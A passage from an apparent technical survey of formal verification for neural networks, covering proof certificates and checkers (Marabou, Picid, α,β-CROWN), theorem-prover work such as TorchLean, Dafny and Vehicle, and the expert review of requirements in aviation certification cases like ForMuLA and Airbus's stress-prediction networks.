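| Collision prediction | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

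The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou took to find the proof, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues left out certificates of 5 MB or more. They attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to use. Faster data structures might therefore reduce the checking time somewhat. They also note that researchers could build the same kind of checker in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq.

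### Picid and a standard format

Marabou's certificates have their own format, so only programs written for Marabou can check them. Picid, the clause-learning verifier built on Marabou, writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs. It puts the SAT solver's reasoning about phases and Marabou's linear arithmetic in one file.

An Alethe step has to list a multiplier for each limit as well as each equation. For the toy case with both neurons active, the step would add the five equations to these inequalities:

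- 2·(1 − x1) ≥ 0
- −t1 ≥ 0 and −t2 ≥ 0
- y − 2.5 ≥ 0

All the variables cancel, leaving −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false. Picid calculates these multipliers exactly, even though the rest of its linear solver uses floating-point numbers.

Isac and colleagues tested Picid on four benchmarks, with networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons. They checked the certificates with Carcara, an independent program that also uses exact arithmetic, although nobody has formally proved it correct. Their results for each benchmark show that, on one processor core, Carcara finished checking 514 certificates and fully accepted 510, or 99.2%. This is lower than the share they report, which is above 99.9%. Picid proved 568 properties, and the other 54 have no checked certificate, either because Picid settled them before it began recording or because Carcara ran out of time or memory.

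In one of the four failures, Carcara rejected the certificate outright. In the other three, the certificates contained holes, which are steps that Picid marks as unproved. Picid tests each Farkas vector before writing it to the file, and writes a hole instead if the test fails. Another solver can then try to fill the hole.

On a query from cersyve, the benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, Picid wrongly reported UNSAT, while Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in Picid's certificate helped to trace the error by marking the parts of the search where it could have occurred. Anyone who relied on the answer alone would have accepted a false property, but requiring a certificate without holes would have prevented this.

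Checking a certificate can take longer than solving the query. On ACAS Xu queries, Carcara took an average of 173 seconds to check certificates that Picid produced on one core, less time than Picid took to solve the queries. On 16 cores, Picid solved queries faster, but the average checking time rose to 329 seconds, more than twice the solving time. Isac and colleagues suspect that checking took longer because each parallel worker writes its own part of the certificate and may prove the same lemmas again.

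### Certificates without multipliers

Certificates can be much shorter if the checker does more of the work. In the format that Duong and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, a certificate only lists the phases at each leaf. The core of the certificate for the toy query would be:

```
(assert (or
  (and (<  N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (<  N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

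N_1 and N_2 are the inputs of the two neurons. The checker first confirms that the list forms a proper tree, which guarantees that the list covers every combination of phases. It then solves each leaf again as a mixed-integer program. For the first leaf, the checker itself has to handle both phases of neuron 2.

Any verifier that splits on neurons can produce such a list, and Duong and colleagues added the format to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Their benchmark has 400 queries about 16 networks, with up to 3,920 neurons or 1.7 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced certificates for between 337 and 400 queries, and the checker confirmed 93.7% of one verifier's certificates and 99.4% of the other's. On 54 queries that Marabou could also solve, the slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

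The verifier NeuralSAT produced certificates with 95 leaves on average and the verifier α,β-CROWN produced certificates with 230, but α,β-CROWN's leaves were easier to solve. A larger certificate can therefore be quicker to check, especially if the checker works on many leaves at once.

The checker has only about 800 lines of code, but it relies on Gurobi, a large commercial optimiser that calculates in floating point. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* assumes in its correctness argument that Gurobi's results are correct, and suggests using several solvers to guard against errors. This is a serious assumption, because researchers have fooled verifiers by causing numerical errors in the verifiers' optimisers. The format therefore protects mainly against bugs in the verifier's code, and less against rounding errors.

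### Certificates in exact fractions

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, takes the opposite approach and leaves no numerical solving to the checker. The verifier may use floating-point numbers during its search, but it has to write every multiplier as an exact fraction. If the constraints are inequalities A·v ≤ b, the checker accepts multipliers y that pass three tests:

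- no multiplier is negative
- yᵀA is exactly 0, so that all the variables cancel
- yᵀb is below 0

The weighted sum then reduces to the false inequality that 0 is at most a negative number. A similar test covers intermediate results. Multipliers that show c·v ≤ τ follows from the constraints must satisfy yᵀA = c and yᵀb ≤ τ. A verifier can therefore certify a tighter bound or a cutting plane as well as a refuted case.

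Because the variables must cancel exactly, a verifier cannot just record the rounded multipliers from its search. A certificate can still be short. Gokavarapu proves that if a case with d variables has no solution, it has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many constraints there are. That limit applies to each leaf, so a search with millions of leaves still gives a long certificate. The paper contributes theorems, checking algorithms and worked examples, but does not establish how large a network the approach could handle.

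### The price in network size

Stronger guarantees have so far come with smaller networks. The table gives the largest network in each set of tests, which is not necessarily the largest that the method could handle:

| Method | Largest network tested | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | 137 neurons | Exact arithmetic and a proof of the checker, with lemmas turned off |
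| Picid with Carcara | 1,024 neurons | Exact arithmetic, but no proof of the checker |
| Marabou with its own checker | 1,750 neurons | A C++ program |
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with lists of phases | 3,920 neurons | Gurobi |
| α,β-CROWN without a certificate | VGG-16, with millions of neurons | No checker |

Picid is much slower than the best tools in the competition even when the networks are the same size, as on ACAS Xu.

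Part of the gap comes from the methods that make verifiers fast. A detailed certificate for bound propagation would have to prove that the verifier's linear bounds on each neuron enclose its output, and Marabou's certificates do not yet support this. Curved functions such as the sigmoid are even harder to certify, because no finite set of phases makes them linear. Lists of phases avoid part of the problem by omitting how the verifier refuted each leaf, but the checker then has to refute each leaf again.

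### What a valid certificate leaves unproved

A valid certificate shows that a particular list of equations and limits has no solution. This implies something about a working system only if several other things are also true.

**The equations must describe the network.** A program translates the network and property files into equations before the proof starts, and an error there goes unnoticed. If the program omitted the toy network's second neuron, so that y = a1, the certificate would correctly prove that y is at most 2, but for the wrong network. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their proof to this translation.

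**The starting limits must be right.** Marabou calculates limits for the hidden neurons before it begins recording, and the Imandra theorem assumes they are correct. If one of these limits in the toy example should be a2 ≤ 2 but a bug made it a2 ≤ 1, the certificate could "prove" that y never reaches 2.5 even if it does.

The checker must work correctly. The Imandra proof greatly reduces the risk of errors in one checker, but users still have to trust Imandra and the computer it runs on.

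The proof assumes that the network runs as the equations describe, in exact arithmetic. Isac and colleagues call modelling a network's actual implementation an open challenge for the whole field.

Even if all of this holds, the property itself may be the wrong one, and no proof checker can detect that.

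## Interactive theorem provers for networks and the systems they control

An interactive theorem prover can establish a fact about a whole class of networks, and Hopfield networks are a simple example. Each of the n neurons in such a network holds +1 or −1, and the neurons update one at a time according to a weighted sum of the others' values. If the weight between two neurons is the same in both directions and no neuron is connected to itself, no update can raise the quantity E = −½xᵀWx + θᵀx, where x lists the neurons' values, W holds the weights and θ the thresholds. The network has only 2ⁿ states, so with a fixed rule for ties it must eventually stop changing. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind in Lean for Hopfield networks of any size, without searching through their states.

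### One meaning for the network

TorchLean's main purpose is to give a network a single mathematical definition. Engineers usually write a network in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and export it to ONNX for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues say this conversion is largely manual and unverified and can introduce errors.

Some exporters run the program once and record the operations it performs, so they miss any branch the program did not take. Suppose a program computes the toy network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), but triples y whenever x1 is negative. An exporter that records a run at x1 = 1 produces the toy network without the tripling, and a verifier correctly proves that this network's output never exceeds 2.5. But the program returns 2.7 at x1 = −0.1 and x2 = 1.

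Other mistakes leave a network that looks normal. A classifier's scores for several images form a table with one row per image and one column per class, and the last layer should add a separate constant to each column. If there are as many images as classes, a program can add the constants to the rows instead without raising an error.

With TorchLean, the engineer writes the network in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch's, and TorchLean converts it to a graph. Each node of the graph records an operation, the shape of its output and the earlier nodes it uses. Shapes are part of each value's type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers do not fit together before anyone runs it. The same graph serves for running, training and bounding the network, and only the kind of value that passes through it changes:

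- With exact real numbers, the toy graph gives y = 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.
- With 32-bit floating-point numbers, it gives the rounded output that a program would compute.
- With intervals, it gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 over the whole square of inputs.
- With CROWN's straight lines, it gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

George and colleagues proved that the interval version is sound. The proof goes through the graph in order. If the values entering a node lie within their intervals, the node's rule guarantees that the output lies within the interval the rule computes. A proof of an operation's rule applies to every network that uses the operation.

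TorchLean can also check bounds from an outside solver such as α,β-CROWN. The solver supplies a certificate containing the bounds for every node, the slopes it chose for neurons whose phase (active or inactive) is undecided, and the phases of the other neurons. Lean then recomputes each node's bounds from those of the nodes before it, and rejects the certificate if any of its bounds are tighter than Lean can derive.

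### What TorchLean proves and how far it reaches

The proofs cover only part of the software. The rules for intervals and straight lines are proved sound only for selected operations. The proof that the graph computes the same function as the original program covers only simple forward programs, and George and colleagues leave arbitrary programs to future work. They did prove that backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives for training, gives the exact derivative of any graph if each operation's derivative rule is correct.

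Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, cannot reason about Lean's own floating-point numbers because the processor handles them outside the logic. George and colleagues therefore wrote a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean and proved that each basic operation in it gives the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined. They have not proved that any particular processor behaves like the model.

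TorchLean can run layers on graphics processors, but its proofs don't cover that code, so users have to assume or test that it agrees with the graph.

George and colleagues tried TorchLean on 30 competition-style queries about classifiers of handwritten digits:

| Method | Proved, out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 | 6.1 s |
| CROWN, in Lean | 6 | 22.6 s |
| CROWN with imported slopes, in Lean | 6 | 14.2 s |
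| α-CROWN outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.4 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, graphics processor | 13 | 7.7 s |

The outside solver proved more than twice as many properties, but its results count as TorchLean proofs only after Lean has replayed them. The runs in Lean are not fully verified either, because a Python script converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files and the calculations used fast floating-point numbers that the kernel cannot check. The soundness theorem covers the method, but these results also depend on the script and on the processor's rounding.

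A second experiment used a classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer. It classified 349 of 360 test digits correctly, and Lean certified 318 as robust for ε = 0.02, taking an average of 0.03 milliseconds each. This was an easy case because a network without hidden layers has no undecided neurons.

A test with a neural controller showed most clearly how much explicit arithmetic slows computation. One round of training against possible counterexamples took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model, roughly 80,000 times as long. At that speed, people can use the model to examine small cases, but it cannot replace ordinary training.

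### A certifier with a proof of its own code

Running a verifier for every new input is often too slow. A certifier instead checks each answer as the network gives it, using a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what the code must achieve and adds hints for the proof, and Dafny uses an SMT solver to prove that the code achieves it.

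The certifier works with ReLU networks whose layers M₁ to Mₙ are matrices without added constants. For every pair of classes i and j, it computes a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the difference between the two scores by at most L·d. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart. L is therefore the product of:

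- the operator norms of M₁ to Mₙ₋₁
- the length of the difference between rows i and j of Mₙ

If the winning score exceeds every other score by more than L·e, no change to the input of size e or less can alter the answer. Size here means straight-line distance, whereas most robustness queries limit the change to each pixel separately.

Suppose the toy network's two hidden neurons serve as the scores for two classes. The first layer has operator norm √2, and the difference between the rows of the last layer has length √2, so L is 2. At x1 = x2 = 0.5 the scores are 1 and 0, and the certifier accepts any e below 0.5, which is exactly right. At x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 1 the scores are 0.5 and 0, and the certifier accepts only e below 0.25, although no change smaller than about 1.1 would alter the answer. The method is often much too cautious because the same L has to cover the whole input space.

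Tobler and colleagues proved in Dafny that whenever the program certifies an output v′ for a distance e:

- for all v with N(v) = v′, and for all u with ‖v − u‖ ≤ e: N(u) gives the same class as N(v)

The theorem covers every possible input to the network, so individual images don't need new proofs. The program computes the values of L once, and each check then takes one multiplication and one comparison per rival class, however large the network is. Tobler and colleagues applied the program to classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs.

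They chose this simple method partly because proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. The proof was worth having, however, because they found three flaws in an earlier certifier of the same type, by Leino and colleagues:

- **Small weights.** A bug produced values of L that were far too small. Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with no special robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which barely changes the function. The old certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were both correctly classified and robust. Attacks broke 8,682 of the answers it had certified.
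- **Equal scores.** The old certifier accepted any output in which all the scores were the same, at any distance. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score 0.
- **Rounding.** For extremely small weights, floating-point arithmetic could make L equal to 0, which would certify almost anything.

The old design also estimated operator norms with an approximate method that can return too small a value, which makes the certifier unsound. The Dafny program uses a slower method that always gives an upper bound, and it calculates with exact fractions. The theorem also assumes that the network computes exactly, but deployed networks usually round their results, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

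### From the network to the car

A certified output is still only a list of numbers. To prove that a car stays on the road, somebody has to combine a proof about the network with a proof about the car. The usual approach is to find a property ψ that connects them:

- the network has the property ψ
- any controller that has the property ψ keeps the car on the road

A verifier can prove the first statement with no information about cars, and a person can prove the second in a theorem prover without looking at the network's weights.

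Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, apply this to a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step:

- the wind changes by at most 1
- the car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind
- the sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25
- the network f receives the new reading s and the previous reading r, and the car adds f(s, r) to its velocity

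The property ψ is that if both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then f(s, r) differs from r − 2s by less than 1.25.

This is enough to keep the car within 3 units of the centre line. Let p be its position now and q its position one step ago. If neither the wind nor the velocity changed, the car would repeat its last move and reach 2p − q. The network adds f(s, r) and the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. If f were r − 2s, the positions would cancel, leaving only sensor errors of at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 0.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, the same argument applies at every step.

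The reachability tools in ARCH-COMP usually stop after at most a few hundred steps, whereas this induction covers every future step. However, a person has to find ψ, and there is no general method for doing so.

### Vehicle and its trust in the solver

Daggitt and colleagues write ψ in Vehicle, a specification language they developed. Vehicle can turn the same text into a training objective, queries for Marabou and definitions for a theorem prover. Agda was originally the only theorem prover it supported, and the 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car theorem in all four.

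A shared source removes the risk of miscopying the property from one tool to another. The choice of prover still matters because provers have different libraries. For example, Agda has no standard library of real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions there, which is safe only for networks without functions such as tanh.

Vehicle gives the theorem prover none of the network's weights, only a function with unknown contents and the assumption that this function satisfies ψ. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can also look up the stored result and compare a digital fingerprint of the network file, so replacing the network invalidates the proof. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the proof still depends on both Vehicle and the solver being correct. If Marabou wrongly reported that the network satisfies ψ, the theorem would still hold for every controller that does satisfy ψ, but the network in the car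 would not be one of them.

Vehicle's developers consider it impractical to load the whole network into the prover. Earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra became too slow as networks grew and supported only three operations, while PyTorch has about 3,500. The part of Vehicle that translates to each prover has fewer than 1,000 lines of code, while the part that handles training and verification has about 60,000.

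### A drug-dosing network

The car moves in discrete steps, which keeps the proof short. Daggitt and colleagues also studied a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, whose concentration in the blood changes continuously. The network's five inputs are the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Its two hidden layers have 128 and 64 neurons.

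After a single dose, the modelled concentration rises to a peak and then declines. If kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, the peak comes at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The property for the network is:

- current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit

The proof requires doses to be at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to reach its peak, so the drug from earlier doses is already declining when a new dose arrives. The total concentration therefore never exceeds the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's peak, and the property keeps that sum within the limit. The same argument applies at every later dose.

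The formula for the peak contains logarithms and exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle. Vehicle therefore gives Marabou fractions slightly above and below the true values, and the user proves in Rocq that these fractions are correct bounds. The whole Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and uses existing libraries for derivatives and limits.

The theorem rules out an overdose in a simplified model that treats the body as a single container. It does not show that the treatment works, because a network that never gave any drug would also satisfy the property.

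### Differential dynamic logic

Engineers can also write the controller and the physics in one formula, using differential dynamic logic. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives an example in which a network f controls a car that follows another. Without its clock variable, the formula is:

- p > v²/(2B) → [a := f(v, p); {p′ = v, v′ = −a}] p > 0

Here p is the gap between the cars, v is the rate at which the gap changes (negative when it closes), and B is a braking rate. The brackets contain a command followed by differential equations, which may run for any length of time. The formula means that p is above 0 after every possible run.

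The property for the network is that f is at most −B whenever p > v²/(2B). If B is 5 m/s² and the gap closes at 20 m/s, this condition requires a gap of more than 40 metres. Braking at B or harder closes the gap by at most 40 metres before the two speeds match, so the cars do not collide. This example is only illustrative, since the controller would have to brake hard even with a kilometre to spare.

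KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Teuber and colleagues combined it with NCubeV, a network verifier, and obtained safety guarantees that hold for unlimited time. Daggitt and colleagues point out that Teuber's group joined the two proofs by hand, so no program checked that both used the same property. Vehicle automates this step but cannot yet use NCubeV. Properties with a term such as v² need a verifier that handles nonlinear constraints, and the existing ones do not support VNN-LIB 2.0, which Vehicle requires.

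Units can cause a mismatch as well. Networks usually work with numbers scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If an output of 1 represents an acceleration of 10 m/s², braking at 5 m/s² corresponds to an output of −0.5, and a verifier can prove that the output is at most −0.5. But if the car's software multiplies the output by 5 instead of 10, an output of −0.5 makes the car brake at only 2.5 m/s². Komendantskaya therefore divides the proof into three parts, which cover the network, the network together with its conversions, and the whole program. The second part would expose this error.

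### Theorems about training

These proofs all concern trained networks, but theorem provers can also establish facts about learning itself. George and colleagues proved in Lean that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error tolerance, some ReLU network with one hidden layer approximates the function to within that tolerance. The result does not show how to find such a network. Other Lean projects have formalised limits on how much worse a trained model can perform on new data than on its training data.

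Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved that a sufficiently wide network fits its training data. The network has p hidden neurons and computes:

- f(x) = (1/√p) · Σⱼ aⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here σ is a smooth, bounded function such as tanh. Training adjusts a and w in infinitely small steps and leaves b fixed. Let r(t) list the network's errors on its m training examples at time t. The neural tangent kernel K is an m-by-m table of how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another. The errors follow r′ = −K·r, so they shrink as long as K's smallest eigenvalue stays above 0.

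Let λ₀ be a positive lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the average K over random starting weights, and let y list the correct outputs. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights:

- ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² · e^(−λ₀t/2)

The main difficulty is a circular dependence. K stays nearly constant only if the neurons move little, and the neurons move little only if the errors shrink quickly, which depends on K. Zhu resolves this by considering the first moment at which a neuron would move too far. Until then the errors shrink quickly, so the total movement is too small for any neuron to move that far.

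For 16 training examples with 8 inputs each, the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons, depending on the data, and for 32 examples with 16 inputs, it requires 10¹⁶ or more. By comparison, the first layer of VGG-16 has about 3 million neurons. Zhu calls these widths "astronomically large" and says the practical impact is narrow. The theorem also excludes ReLU networks, and it assumes that λ₀ is positive without proving this for any particular way of choosing the starting weights.

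Writing the proof in Lean improved the theory. Zhu noticed that one step used a needlessly pessimistic measure of randomness, and estimated that a better one would reduce the width required for that step by a factor of 36 to 121. The overall width required would not change, because a different step determines it. The current version also proves that the neurons move little, which the version Zhu first submitted for review had assumed.

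The Lean files still contain an older theorem that relies on an assumption wide networks generally cannot meet, according to Zhu's calculation. Lean accepts the theorem because its conclusion follows from the assumption.

### Comparing the trusted bases

The trusted base grows as a theorem gets closer to a working machine. A purely mathematical result depends on little besides the prover, whereas a theorem about a car also depends on the solver and the model of the car:

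| Work | What the theorem covers | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's training theorem | Sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer | Lean's kernel and standard axioms |
| TorchLean's bounds | All inputs in a region, for supported operations | Lean, any imported files, and the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network |
| Dafny certifier | All inputs within a set distance of one with a certified output | Dafny, its solver and compiler, and the match between the exact network and the deployed one |
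| Vehicle with Marabou | The whole system, for unlimited time | The theorem prover, Vehicle, Marabou, the model of the car or patient, and the deployed network's arithmetic |
| KeYmaera X with NCubeV | The whole system, for unlimited time | Both tools, the link made by hand, the model of motion, and the deployed network's arithmetic |

Certificates could remove Marabou from this list. Vehicle states ψ as an explicit assumption in Isabelle, and Daggitt and colleagues suggest that an imported certificate could replace that assumption with a proof. Isabelle would then have to represent the actual network, which has so far been too slow for all but small networks.

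## Expert review of requirements and assumptions

A prover can only check the statement it is given. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains how a draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, separates validation from verification. Validation establishes that the requirements are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose, and verification establishes that the network meets them. Provers can do much of the verification, but validation depends on people, who have to judge whether the property expresses the safety need, whether the input region X matches real operation, whether any model of the physical system is accurate, and whether a counterexample matters.

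### Whether the property expresses the safety need

Safety engineers normally judge the requirements and assumptions together with people who know the equipment, such as pilots or structural engineers. Their main evidence is the safety assessment, which lists how the system could fail and how serious each failure would be. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the US regulator, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list what else a reviewer should see, including requirements that capture the network's intended function, safety constraints and operating environment. They leave open how much evidence is enough.

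A property can be too strict, like ACAS Xu's property 2, which 35 networks violated in ways that turned out to be acceptable. It can also be too weak. For example, a drug-dosing network that never gives any drug satisfies a property that only forbids overdoses. A missing property is harder to notice, because a prover checks only the properties it is given.

With ordinary software, engineers can look for missing requirements mechanically, by writing tests from the requirements and measuring which parts of the program those tests run. If no test reaches some piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this does not work for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds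 that engineers cannot trace individual weights or neurons back to particular requirements. Reviewers therefore have to find missing requirements mainly by thinking about the system and its hazards.

### Whether the input region matches real operation

Aviation engineers call the conditions for which they design a network its operational design domain. Operations specialists know which conditions occur in service, sensor engineers know which values the instruments can output, and data specialists can compare both with recordings. Together they must turn that knowledge into a region X that a verifier can use.

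The usual shortcut is to let X be the box bounded by the lowest and highest values of each input in the training data. Liu, of the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, objects in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that this treats the inputs as independent, while real sensor readings are often strongly correlated. The box then contains combinations that never occur, and a counterexample among them is of no use for certification. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest convex region that contains every recorded point.

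The toy network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows the difference. Suppose that in every recording x2 = −x1, with x1 between −1 and 0.5, and that y must not exceed 1.2. The box lets x2 range from −0.5 to 1 independently of x1, so it includes the point x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, where y is 1.5, and the verifier reports a counterexample. The convex hull is the line segment on which the recordings lie. On that segment y = ReLU(2·x1), which is at most 1, so the property holds.

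A hull needs only linear constraints, because every point in it is a weighted average of recorded points. Liu reports that leading verifiers support hulls directly. But a smaller region is an improvement only if the points it leaves out cannot occur. If one sensor in the example fails and sticks at 1, the system may receive the input that the hull excludes. A hull can also include impossible inputs, such as the points halfway between two separate clusters of recordings. Someone who knows the sensors therefore still has to examine the region.

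The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that they have covered the whole domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, describe this as a demand for proof that no critical gaps exist, and argue that it is difficult to meet with existing methods when there are many parameters. If engineers divide each of five parameters into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations. With 20 parameters there are 10²⁰, and no dataset could contain an example of each. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for the domain but gives no guidelines on tools and methods for meeting them.

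### Whether the model of the physical system is right

Theorems about a car or a patient also depend on a model of how the car moves or how the body absorbs a drug. Control engineers or pharmacologists judge such a model by comparing its predictions with measurements, preferably ones not used to build it.

A small error in an assumption can invalidate a proof. The proof that a network keeps a car within 3 units of the centre line assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per step. If it can change by 1.2, the limit becomes 3.2 and the proof fails, although the network still has the property that Marabou verified. Weather records without any change above 1 would support the assumption, but they could not rule out a larger change in the future.

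Measurements can also come from the wrong population. The kidneys remove vancomycin from the blood, so a model fitted to patients with healthy kidneys would overestimate how fast the drug clears in patients with kidney disease. Even if the model passed every check against the original patients, the theorem about overdoses would not rule out an overdose in someone with kidney disease.

### Whether a counterexample matters

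When a verifier finds a counterexample, specialists usually replay it in a simulator. They need to know whether the input could arise in service, what the system would do next, and whether another safeguard would activate.

Liu, Cofer and a colleague at Boeing used Marabou to examine a Boeing network that plans how an aircraft should avoid another one. According to Cofer's summary, the network always turns its own aircraft away when the two fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it does not turn away when the other aircraft is approaching at the minimum distance, which Cofer classes as unintended behaviour. How serious this is depends partly on the rest of the aircraft. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer also describes, for example, a separate monitor compared a network's plan with one from a conventional backup planner and could switch between them.

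Reviewers may dismiss a real fault because the input looks unusual, or have a network retrained because of an input that no sensor could produce. A team under time pressure may also be tempted to shrink X until the counterexample lies outside it. If the team changes the boundary only because the proof failed with the old one, the new proof is worth very little.

### ForMuLA: a maintenance network

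Collins Aerospace and EASA worked through these questions for an industrial neural network in a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). They published their report in April 2023. According to EASA, the network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Its estimates are for maintenance on the ground, not for decisions in flight.

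The network is a deep convolutional one. It receives a time window of condition indicators, which are quantities calculated from sensor data to track wear, and returns an estimate of the life that remains. Engineers wrote several kinds of requirement for it:

- **Stability or robustness.** A small change to the indicators must not change the estimate by more than a set amount: for all x′ close to x, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.
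- **Monotonicity.** The estimate must respond to growing wear in the right direction, since bearings do not repair themselves.
- **If-then.** If the indicators lie in stated ranges, the estimate must lie in a stated range. For example, if every indicator is below its alarm level, the estimate might have to be at least 200 hours.

Research papers on verification usually use "local robustness" for what Cofer's account of the draft standard calls stability, which concerns small changes around training data. In that account, "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the operating domain. A certificate of "robustness" could therefore satisfy a researcher without covering the inputs an aviation reviewer is asking about.

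Monotonicity is ambiguous too. "As vibration rises, the estimate must not rise" might compare two windows, one with more vibration than the other, or it might describe a single window in which vibration rises from one reading to the next. A verifier would accept either version. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) had to specify that in one case monotonicity referred to the sequence of an indicator's values within the window, not to how the estimate depends on that indicator.

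The requirements are meant to hold for every window the network could receive. To make verification manageable, Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with local properties around the test data points. They wrote these as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verifier. They also developed a two-step method that combines abstract interpretation, which can prove a property but not refute it, with simulations that search for counterexamples. If both steps fail for a local property, it remains unknown whether that property holds.

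Numerical results from Kirov and colleagues confirmed that the approach was workable for this network. But proofs around test points don't cover the space between them. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to show experimentally that the substitution is adequate and to bound mathematically what it misses. Until this is done, a reviewer has to judge whether the test points represent the bearings in service.

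The proofs were meant to serve EASA's objectives for learning assurance, which deal with errors in training from data. EASA names the stability of the learning algorithm and the stability of the trained model as targets. A learning algorithm is stable if training on slightly different data would give a similar network. A proof about one finished network bears directly only on the stability of the trained model. EASA concluded that formal methods could also help to assess robustness and intended behaviour, and that statistical techniques could help with data quality. It found that the tools still needed to scale better, particularly for models with many inputs, and did not recommend any specific tool.

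Much of the case for the network still depended on human judgement. Statistics can show that two datasets have similar distributions, but an engineer who knows bearings has to judge whether the data include every important way bearings wear out. Engineers also have to choose ε. A limit that treats errors in both directions alike may be unsuitable here, because an estimate 50 hours too low wastes part of a bearing's life, while one 50 hours too high may leave a worn bearing in service.

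Outsiders can examine some of these choices. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the trained models, example properties, test data and the procedure for generating the properties. The network also became part of the yearly verification competition.

### Airbus: limits chosen by structural engineers

Airbus has used abstract interpretation and other formal methods on conventional avionics software for years. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) applies them to prototype networks that predict the stress in parts of an aircraft's structure. The networks stand in for slow engineering simulations, which would let Airbus plan maintenance around each aircraft's history instead of assuming the worst case for the whole fleet. Each network has 216 load inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons and 81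 stress outputs.

Experts in aircraft structures supplied the knowledge behind the stability requirement. Each load may change by up to 5% of its value, and then:

- a predicted stress between −10 and 10 (in normalised units) may change by at most 1
- any other predicted stress may change by at most 5% of its value

Airbus checked stability by random sampling before it had formal tools. Ducoffe and colleagues instead ran an attack on each of 1,000 test points, then CROWN on the points where the attack found no violation, and finally an exact mixed-integer solver on the points CROWN could not decide. For a network trained for 500 passes through the data, the attack refuted stability at 448 points, CROWN proved it at 529 and the solver proved it at the other 23. The three steps together took less than a third of the time the exact solver needed alone.

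The tools settled every point, but people still have to interpret the 448 failures. One difficulty is that the allowed change drops abruptly at a prediction of 10. A prediction of 9.9 may change by 1, while a prediction of 10.1 may change by only 0.505. A shift of 0.6 is therefore acceptable at 9.9 but a violation at 10.1, although the stresses are nearly the same.

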